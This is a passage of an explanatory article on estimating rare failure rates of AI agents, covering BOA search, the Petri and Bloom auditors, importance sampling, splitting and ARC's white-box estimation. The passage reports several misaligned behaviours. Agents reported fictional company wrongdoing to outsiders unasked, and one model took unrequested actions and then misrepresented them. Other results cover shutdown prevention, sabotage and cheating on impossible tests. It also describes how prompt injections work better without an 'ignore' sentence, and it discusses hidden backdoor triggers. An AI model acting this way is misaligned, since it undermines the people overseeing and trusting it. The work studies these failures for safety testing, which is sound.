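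To choose which branch to extend, BOA generates five 100-token continuations of each branch, and a second model, the grader, rates how safe they are. Near the start of a reply, BOA explores many different openings. Further along, it favours the branches that seem most likely to end in an unsafe reply, even if the agent would rarely take them.

BOA skips paths that are too improbable to matter, using a limit that Lin and colleagues call the likelihood budget. It compares each path's probability with the average probability of the agent's own replies up to the same length, and keeps the path if it is at least a fraction ε as likely, where the tester chooses ε. A fixed cut-off would not work, because every long path is improbable. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a path of 100 tokens has a probability of about two in 10 billion.

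The safety score is the total probability of the safe paths within the budget, divided by the total probability of all paths within the budget. A score of 1 means that all these paths are safe, and a score of 0 means that none are.

This score can differ greatly from the agent's chance of acting safely, because a few very likely paths raise the average that sets the limit. Suppose the agent has two options at every token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability of a reply is then 0.82 per token (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.82^100 for 100 tokens. With ε = 0.001, a path is within the budget only if it contains at most seven of the less likely tokens. Replies contain ten on average, and only 21% contain seven or fewer. If safe replies make up 20 of these 21 percentage points, the safety score is 0.95. But the score excludes the other 79% of replies, so the chance of an unsafe reply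 could be anywhere from 1% to 80%.

In practice, BOA doesn't list every path within the budget. Lin and colleagues stopped each search after at most ten minutes, and they describe their experiment's scores as the share of explored paths that the grader judged safe. That share also depends on how BOA searches.

### What BOA found on 72 prompts

Lin and colleagues tested BOA on two Llama and two Qwen models, all freely available, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They took their prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks that tempt or trick agents into unsafe actions. They first ran each model once on the whole collection, taking the most probable token at each step. They then chose some prompts that all four models had handled safely, some that none had, and some with mixed results. They report a total of 72 prompts, but their counts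 for eight risk categories add up to only 48.

Across all prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average safety score of 0.53 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.52. On the prompts with mixed results, the same Qwen model scored 0.55 and the smallest Llama model scored 0.18. A smaller experiment used seven prompt-injection attacks, some of which began by telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the search on 72 prompts, and the last three show average safety scores under these attacks.

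| Model | Tokens per prompt | Seconds per prompt | Original attack | Attack without the "ignore" sentence | Original attack, with a warning to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 92,900 | 358 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 6,700 | 122 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 12,800 | 139 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1,100 | 190 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

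Removing the "ignore" sentence made the attack more effective against all four models. Lin and colleagues think such sentences trigger refusals because developers have trained models to refuse them, while a plain instruction resembles the rest of the tool's output. Seven attacks are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Still, a tester who tries only obvious attacks could easily conclude that an agent is safer than it is.

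The warning in the last column, not to trust instructions from outside sources, helped every model. A more general safety reminder helped three of them, but the smallest Llama model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.33. A search like this can therefore help a developer choose between safeguards, even if the scores are poor estimates of real failure rates.

Searching all 72 prompts took modest compute, between 2.4 and 7.2 hours per model on Nvidia H100 processors. Lin and colleagues say that most searches used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. The smallest Llama model used far more because it kept making invalid tool calls and retrying. The figure of 1,100 tokens for the largest model is strangely low, since scoring a single branch takes 500 tokens of continuations and 1,100 would cover only two branches. Either the count excludes these continuations or the search hardly explored that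 model's options.

The experiment also doesn't show that BOA is better than repeated sampling. Its only baseline was one run per prompt, whereas a fair comparison would give random sampling the same computing time. If an agent acts unsafely in 5% of runs on some prompt, 20 ordinary runs have a 64% chance of revealing it. If it does so in only one run in 1,000, the chance is 2%. A guided search ought to have an advantage for such rare failures, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how large it is.

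BOA also needs the probability of each token, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide. It assumes that a given tool call always gets the same response, so it would not explore what the agent does when a website is slow or another user has just changed a file.

### Language models that test other models

Most agents now meet a wider range of situations than any team could cover with handwritten scenarios, so several developers and government institutes use language models as testers. Anthropic released Petri for this purpose in October 2025. A researcher describes what to investigate in a short text called a seed instruction, and a model called the auditor plays everyone except the model under test. The auditor writes the user's messages, invents tools and their results, and can set the standing instructions that a developer would normally give the model.

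If one approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. It can also write the opening words of the tested model's reply. A third model, the judge, then scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception and flattery, so researchers know which transcripts to read first.

In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, but that ranking is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was in a test. The individual transcripts were more informative. In some, an agent doing a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, found evidence of wrongdoing at its fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders without asking anyone. Some models did this even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless,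 such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea.

Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time to find out what caused this. Agents made fewer attempts to report wrongdoing when their instructions gave them less freedom to act independently, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. For GPT-5, the average score for this behaviour fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05 once the instructions no longer encouraged independent action. Experiments like this make a single example more useful because they show the developer which conditions to change and help a tester judge whether those conditions are likely in use.

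The version that Anthropic released in January 2026 had 181 seed instructions. Two different auditors ran each one on every model, and three judges from different companies scored all the transcripts, giving each model 1,086 scores. Anthropic found that newer models mostly behaved better than their predecessors. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the simulated user asked. Using several auditors and judges reduces the risk that a result comes from one model's quirks, although language models may still share blind spots.

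Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for studying one known behaviour in depth. A language model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user and the tools in each. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result, the elicitation rate, is the share that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including sabotage when instructed and resistance to being shut down, with 300 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour.

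The rates Bloom produces are closer to hit rates than to failure rates in use, because its scenarios exist to provoke the behaviour and each conversation continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. The results also depend on which model plays the user and the tools. When Gupta and colleagues tested a model instructed to become more and more cheerful, the difference from the ordinary model was about six points with most testers but only one point with GPT-5 as the tester.

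### Checking what the auditors report

Nobody knows the true rate of most of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known faults. They gave each model one of ten quirks, such as flattery or deliberately poor research, through instructions hidden from the judge. Bloom gave the altered model clearly higher scores than the unaltered one for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, and in the transcripts the unaltered model promoted itself just as much.

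This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, persistent tendency. It is much weaker evidence that Bloom can detect rare failures, because a model with standing instructions to flatter people will probably do so in most of the 50 conversations in each test.

They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the judge models they tried, ranked the transcripts much as the human scorers did, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). Agreement was highest for clear cases at either end of the scale. But the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes they noticed in earlier transcripts, so agreement may be somewhat lower for new behaviours. They also advise against using Bloom where the judge would have to decide whether code works or whether the agent finished a task.

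The tested model may also notice that invented tools are fake. For the January 2026 version, Anthropic rewrote many scenarios and added a model that rejects implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Across Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Some models overlooked these opportunities, so their clean runs should not count as passes.

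*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a language model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is the audit. If the audit is convincing, the model should choose wrongly about half the time. In five scenarios where an agent had to make a program pass an impossible test without altering the test, the model chose wrongly in 4.6% of comparisons with ordinary Petri audits. The error rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tools and program code.

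The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the task. This is mildly reassuring, but a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain a situation is real, and audits that fool a judge a third of the time would not reveal that.

Real materials left the rate close to zero in a scenario where an agent learns of its own shutdown and can prevent it. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials then raised it only to 19.3%. The situation itself looked like a test, and Kissane and colleagues found that genuine conversations can too. Their judge mistook real but harmful requests for tests more often than it did ordinary coding work. A tester who discards every scenario that a model considers unrealistic will therefore also discard some things that real users do.

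One solution is to simulate less. The third version of Petri, covered in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, May 2026), has an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it runs audits inside real coding products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their actual instructions and tools. The auditor has less freedom to arrange the situation, but the behaviour it finds is closer to what customers would see. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops Petri, and Anthropic hopes the nonprofit's independence will make the results more credible.

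### Failures that a search will miss

A search finds the kinds of failure that its signal measures. If a judge looks for deception, an agent that honestly reports deleting the wrong file may get a good score. A search that minimises a robot's reward will miss damage that the reward doesn't count, such as a scratched floor. The seed instructions also limit what a search finds, and Anthropic says its original 111 were too few to explore many unusual situations.

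A weak search can also create false confidence. Kohli and colleagues point out that many image classifiers seemed robust under weak attacks but classified essentially no images correctly under stronger ones. When a search finds no new failures, the report should therefore include how many attempts the search made, what it could change and which known failures it found. A good way to check whether a search can find known failures is to plant a few faults in a copy of the agent, as Gupta and colleagues did.

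Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide triggers in it that no feasible amount of testing, however well designed, will find.

### When random testing is faster

Choosing cases carefully takes time that a tester could spend running more random ones. Böhme and Paul worked out when careful choice is worthwhile in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2016). They divide the possible inputs into k kinds, each of which either always fails or never does. Systematic testing never tries the same kind twice, but each test takes c times as long as a random one. The goal is to test kinds that together make up a share x of all use.

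After n random tests, a kind that makes up a share p of use remains untested with a probability of about e^(−np), so it adds p × e^(−np) to the expected untested share. This is never more than 1/(e × n), whatever p is. All k kinds together therefore leave at most k/(e × n) untested, and n = k/(e × (1 − x)) random tests are enough on average. Systematic testing, taking the kinds in random order, needs x × k tests. Random testing is therefore faster whenever

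c > 1/(e × x × (1 − x)).

The limit does not depend on the number of kinds. For x = 90%, it is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41 milliseconds for systematic testing to have any chance of being faster overall. The actual break-even time is often shorter and depends on how common each kind is.

| Share of use to cover | Break-even cost if all kinds are equally common | Cost above which random testing is always faster on average |
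|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 times a random test | 4.1 times |
| 99% | 4.7 times | 37 times |
| 99.9% | 6.9 times | 368 times |

Suppose running an agent on a recorded customer request costs 50 cents, and having an auditor invent and play out a new scenario costs $5. Because the auditor's tests cost ten times as much (c = 10), random requests will cover 90% of use for less money, even if the auditor never repeats itself. They will also cover 99% for less money if all kinds of request are equally common. If instead each episode takes ten minutes to run and choosing the case carefully adds a minute, c is only 1.1 and the careful choice is worthwhile.

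Böhme and Paul also tried a mixed strategy that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when these are likely to find more errors in the same time. In their experiments, it did about as well as the better of the two methods or outperformed both. The strategy also suits agent testing, because random episodes reveal the common failures with little effort but soon start repeating what the tester already knows.

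Their analysis assumes that the tester has no idea which kinds are likely to fail. A search with a good signal has a much larger advantage, as when it finds five conditions in 100 tries instead of 3.2 million. Even if each of those tries took 1,000 times as much effort as a random test, random testing would still take 32 times as much effort in total.

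## How to estimate failure rates too small to observe

A search for failures usually finds them more often than they occur in normal use, but a tester who knows how much more likely the search made each case can correct for the difference. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate failure rates far too small for random testing to measure. Its main weakness is that it can miss a whole kind of failure and still give an estimate that looks precise.

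### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all cases. To estimate it, the tester draws cases from another distribution Q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. The tester then weights each failure by the density ratio P(x)/Q(x), so a failure in a case that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of episodes.

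To see why this works, take the average over draws from the proposal:

sum of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = sum of P(x) × f(x) = p.

The estimate is therefore right on average for any proposal that can produce every case in which the agent might fail.

Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of request and never on any other, and this kind makes up one in a million requests in ordinary use. The tester writes a program that produces it 10% of the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. In 1,000 episodes the tester sees about 100 failures with a total weight of about 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is 0.001/1,000, or one in a million.

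The number of failures has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the standard error of the estimate is about 10% of p. Random testing also needs about 100 failures for this precision, which would take 100 million episodes. (The earlier figure of 384/p was higher because it required an error below 10% in 95% of tests.)

### When the proposal misses half the failures

Now suppose the one-in-a-million failure rate comes from two kinds of request, each making up one in 2 million requests, and the tester knows about only one of them. The program produces the known kind 10% of the time and never produces the other. Each failure has a weight of 0.000005, and 1,000 episodes again contain about 100 failures. The estimate is one in 2 million, half the true rate. Its standard error is still about 10%, so the tester would report with 95% confidence that the rate is between 0.4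 and 0.6 in a million.

The result is hardly better if the proposal can produce the other kind but almost never does. If it does so once in 10 million episodes, the estimate is right on average, but 9,999 out of 10,000 such tests give half the true rate. The remaining test includes an episode of the other kind, with a weight of 5, and gives an estimate about 5,000 times too high.

A more useful way to check for this gap is to build a second proposal from different ideas about what could go wrong and compare the two estimates. Testers often check that the weights of all episodes, including the harmless ones, average about 1, but this would not reveal the gap because the missing requests contribute only half a millionth to the average.

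The tester can also draw half of the cases from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single unexpected failure distorts the estimate much less. But 500 ordinary episodes would still almost certainly include none of the missing failures.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

A good proposal requires knowing roughly where the agent fails. For trained agents that fail very rarely, Uesato and colleagues trained a network, the failure predictor, to estimate the chance of failure from the starting conditions. Collecting enough falls from the final humanoid agent would have taken too long, so they trained the predictor on episodes recorded during the agent's training, when it fell more often.

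The predictor also took as input how far each version of the agent had progressed in training and how much random variation the developers had added to its actions. This allowed it to combine data from many versions. Using these recordings required no new episodes.

If every case either always fails or never does, the best proposal draws only failing cases, in their ordinary proportions. But real agents may fail on some runs of a case and not on others. The variance of the estimate then depends on the proposal through the sum of P(x)² × f(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the ordinary probability of case x, Q(x) is its probability under the proposal, and f(x) is the agent's failure rate on it. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x).

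The square root gives extra weight to cases that fail only occasionally, because their failures are harder to measure. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000, and fails 1% of the time on another kind, which makes up one in 100. Each kind causes half of the failures. Drawing the second kind ten times as often as the first, as the square-root rule requires, takes about 40% fewer episodes than drawing both equally often for the same precision.

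Uesato and colleagues applied the rule by drawing ordinary starting conditions, accepting each with probability √f(x), using the predictor's estimate of f(x), and running the agent only on those they accepted. Rejecting a condition takes almost no time, while each episode requires a full simulation. To search for a single failure, they drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. They repeated this until the agent failed.

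| | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

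The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are for estimates that fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, finding a failure took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

The predictor helped estimation much less than search because a search can stop at the easiest failure, while an estimate has to cover all of them. A factor of three is a loose standard, since an estimate that missed half the failures would meet it. But Uesato and colleagues also tried stricter and looser standards, and the predictor did much better than random testing under each. They measured the true rates separately, using 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

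The method also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Even after 500,000 episodes, random testing had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor quickly identified the weak versions and led to a choice that was over three times as reliable. Taking the last version would have worked poorly, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

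This method depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar cases. The predictor doesn't have to estimate how often the final agent fails, because the method's efficiency comes from ranking the cases correctly. If the final agent fails one-thousandth as often as an early version in every case, the ranking is still correct. But training can introduce new failures. If early versions of the records agent could not use the bulk-delete tool, their episodes would not show when the final version misuses it.

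Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents. They note that a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, which makes it less likely to neglect a dangerous case. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any in its data. They also suggest running random testing alongside the method and using the random-testing estimate if several failures turn up. This at most doubles the work of random testing alone, but does not help with failures too rare for random testing to find.

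### Rare inputs to language models

A rare failure in a language model can come from an unusual input or from an unusual reply to an ordinary input. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied unusual inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small models that always gave their most probable next token, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. A "failure" meant that the model's next token was a particular one.

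This artificial task let them find the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then gave each estimation method the equivalent of only about 65,000 runs. Random testing with that many runs would nearly always produce an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. The simpler one raised the probability of each input token according to how strongly it tended to favour the target. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that gave the target a high score. The second method can pick up effects that depend on several tokens together, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two input tokens are the same.

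The other two methods used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input. One, a simple baseline, fitted a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score. The other split the final activations from each run into a part that raises the target's score and a remainder, then combined the first part from each run with the remainder from every other run. If the two parts are independent, 65,000 real runs give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and some of these may produce the target even if no real run did.

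Both importance sampling methods had lower average errors than the method that recombined activations, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The simple form of importance sampling did best on the smaller models, and the random walk did best on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

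The ranking depends partly on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton used a measure that gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not know the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison with a measure that gives a finite penalty for zero.

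Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The recombination method never gave zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A new method from Parulekar and Liu, which also works on activations, was the most accurate on two of the three models and about as accurate as recombination on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better than the new method because it mostly overestimated. A tester deciding whether a system could cause a disaster may reasonably prefer overestimates.

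All these results are for tiny models and a single output token. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out one dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long replies or actions in the outside world.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and a score shows how close each attempt came to it. The tester runs 1,000 attempts, keeps the best 100, and makes varied copies of them until there are 1,000 again, all at least as close to failure as the worst of the 100. After six such stages, each with a one in ten chance, the attempts reach the failure. Multiplying the six shares gives the estimate:

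1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000.

In ideal conditions the standard error is about 23%. Random testing would need more than 18 million episodes to match that. In practice, the copies may be too similar to each other, or the score may lead the tester towards only some of the failures. Splitting also doesn't work if the only signal is whether the agent failed, which is why Uesato and colleagues learned from weaker agents.

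Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a network's activations instead of to text because activations, unlike words, can change gradually. But they have to generate new activations from a fitted distribution, and some of these may not correspond to any real input. They traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of this distribution.

Splitting can also work on replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) regularly move computing time from partly written replies that look harmless to ones that seem more likely to end in the rare event. If the tester continues one of these likelier replies in ten ways, each continuation counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate doesn't become too high. The method needs no second model and no training, and it was more efficient and more reliable than plain sampling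 on safety-related tasks with small and large models.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) presents a more general set of tools for generating rare outputs, estimating their probabilities and analysing the errors. Its method works with complete replies and favours those that score highly on the property the tester is studying.

### Rare replies to the same request

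A language model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if asked again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get past the models' safeguards. They first had each model write one reply to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step. They then sampled 10,000 replies to each request in the normal, partly random way. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful.

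| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many replies, even a very accurate judge could produce misleading figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. Only 17.9% of Olmo's requests were flagged, which suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was no higher than about two in 100,000. If the judge was equally accurate on the other models' replies, false alarms cannot explain most of the increase for Llama and Qwen, but they could explain much of it for Phi-4.

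Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of each model to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the copy, and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

These weights can vary enormously because slight differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply over a long reply. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the copy close to the original. They blended the two models' predictions, and could also have the original finish a reply that the copy had started. Each token the original writes has a ratio of exactly 1, so it doesn't change the weight. They used a tenth of the requests to look for settings that made the copy concentrate on the harmful replies the original was most likely to give.

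The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to give about the same estimates. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 plain samples would usually contain no harmful reply. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions, with the largest gains where the behaviour was rarest.

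The comparison used 10,000 plain samples as the reference and left out requests for which these contained no harmful reply, so it doesn't show that the method works for much smaller probabilities. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. If the altered copy rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original is most likely to give, such an estimate could be far too low, as in the example where the proposal missed half the failures.

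The estimates also changed greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, aiming to keep the meaning and not to get past any safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimate rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. When the researchers sampled replies in the normal way to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear after fewer attempts.

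The estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to risk in use. If users chose equally among the 25 rewordings of the xenophobia request, Phi-4 would give a harmful reply at least 0.76% of the time (19% divided by 25), about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A tester who wants the overall rate needs to sample many wordings, even if the estimate for each one becomes less precise.

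Testing an agent this way would be harder. The tester needs access to the model's internals, or at least its token probabilities. An agent also writes many messages in each episode, and the weights for all of them must be multiplied together. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, without intermediate reasoning. They suggest using a simulated user to extend the method to longer conversations.

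### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as a copy from before safety training. They can blend the two versions' scores for each possible next token, measure the failure rate at several blend ratios, and extend the trend to estimate the failure rate of the safer version alone.

Suppose a blend with 40% of the original complies with a harmful request in 10% of runs. With 60% of the original it complies in 1% of runs, and with 80% in 0.1%. Each extra 20 percentage points divides the rate by ten, so extending the trend gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original. The tester needs only enough runs to measure the three higher rates.

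Experiments with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, found that the logarithm of the compliance rate followed a roughly straight line once the rate was below 50%. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling and also beat importance sampling. But the experiments measured how well each method distinguished requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 runs from those it always refused, so they show that the method can identify the riskier requests, but not that its estimated rates are accurate.

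A serious objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the original records agent deletes data once in a million episodes and overwrites it with wrong values once in 100,000, while a less careful version usually deletes data and almost never overwrites it. Blends of the two will then mostly fail by deleting data, and extrapolating from them will give a data-loss rate of one in a million episodes, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

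More runs would make this prediction more precise but not more accurate, because the trend may not stay straight. Importance sampling can miss the same failures, but with enough runs its estimate would approach the true rate if the proposal can produce them. Extrapolation has no such guarantee. A tester can compare the prediction with plain sampling on failures common enough to measure, though the trend may still differ for rarer ones.

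### Estimating risk without finding a bad input

All the approaches so far, except those based on activations, require the tester to produce examples of the failure. That may be impossible if the failure has a well-hidden trigger. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes from the news that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on old articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit.

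A cryptographic hash function is a more precise example. It turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives one chosen 256-bit string, so a search would fail and importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But we can easily estimate it as 1/2^256 by treating the output as random.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate the probability of a neural network's failure from its internal structure. In its example, an action is catastrophic only when 20 features are active together, and each feature is active 1% of the time. A tester could measure each frequency, because 1% is common enough to observe. Multiplying the 20 frequencies gives (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, even if the tester never sees all 20 features active together. This assumes that the features are independent, which they probably would not be in a real network.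 Small errors also multiply, so if each frequency were 10% too high, the product would be nearly seven times too high.

One way to estimate the failure rate is to start with a description of the input distribution and calculate how each layer of the network changes it. The simplest version assumes that the activations in each layer follow a bell curve, and describes them by their averages and how they vary together. This can be badly wrong because it doesn't record how each activation was computed. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer computes the same answer again and checks that the two agree. They always agree, but a method that treats them as separate coin tosses would put the chance of agreement at half.

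In 2024 the Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, and experiments by Wu and Hilton confirmed this. The Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods, which the researchers did not try, might have done even better. Parulekar and Liu's later results are more favourable to methods based on activations, but they cover only the same small models.

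In 2025 the Center adopted a more specific goal, which *ARC progress update* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The researchers conjecture that if people can estimate a quantity by random sampling, they can estimate it at least as well by reasoning about its structure, although they may need hints about what that structure is. Hilton argues that random sampling is a blind search, so an informed search should do no worse.

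The Center achieved this in 2026 for simple networks with random, untrained weights and inputs that followed a bell curve (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Their method estimates the average output without running the network on any input. It tracks the averages and variances in each layer, along with cumulants that describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

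The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the probability that a network's output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, random sampling is useless for probabilities well below one in 5,695. Their method's typical error stayed below 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about one in 570,000. It outperformed the alternatives until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

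The method has not replaced sampling even for random networks. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at the width tested. The current software also often takes longer to run, despite doing fewer calculations. The Alignment Research Center has since used related methods on other random problems, including random logic puzzles, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites the public to improve on the method for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

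Trained networks are much harder to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complicated relationships between activations important, and the current method would ignore them. The Center plans to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Inspecting only the finished network may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its output for each input.

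The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says this part of the plan is half-baked. The researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of recording structure and using it in an estimate, and the author would treat continued failure to do so as a serious warning sign. They have also done little work on realistic inputs, such as the requests people send to a chatbot.

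Failure rates are even harder to estimate for agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on a long series of outputs and on the tools it calls. Hilton accepts that a useful method would have to handle all of this, including any programs the agent runs, and agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious". For now, testers have to estimate an agent's failure rate with sampling methods, which cover only the failures that the samples can reach.

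## How to forecast failures at deployment scale from a small test

A deployed agent usually handles far more requests than any test contains, so the worst of them will probably be worse than anything the tester saw. If the tester can measure how close each request came to causing a failure, they may be able to use the few most dangerous ones to estimate how quickly the worst case grows with the number of requests. Jones and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. It worked fairly well on queries written by one language model, but its forecasts were too low on a set of real users' prompts.

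### Why more queries include worse ones

Suppose we rank all the queries that users might send by elicitation probability, the chance that a query makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 random queries will typically include one from about the top 0.1%, and a deployment of 100,000 one from about the top 0.001%. (The chance that at least one of n queries is in the top 1/n is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%.) The deployment queries are no more dangerous on average, but the most dangerous one is likely to be worse than any in the test because the sample is larger.

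A tester with 1,000 queries can't measure the top 0.001% directly, but extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families as the sample grows, much as the average of many independent values tends to follow a bell curve almost regardless of where the values come from. The family depends on how quickly extreme values become rarer.

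Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. In a Gumbel distribution, the chance of a value above x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is tiny, the whole chance is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is −(x − μ)/β. This is a straight line in x, so each fixed rise in x divides the share of values above it by the same factor. A tester who can see the start of the line can extend it.

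### Fitting a line to the ten worst queries

The method has five steps. All logarithms are natural.

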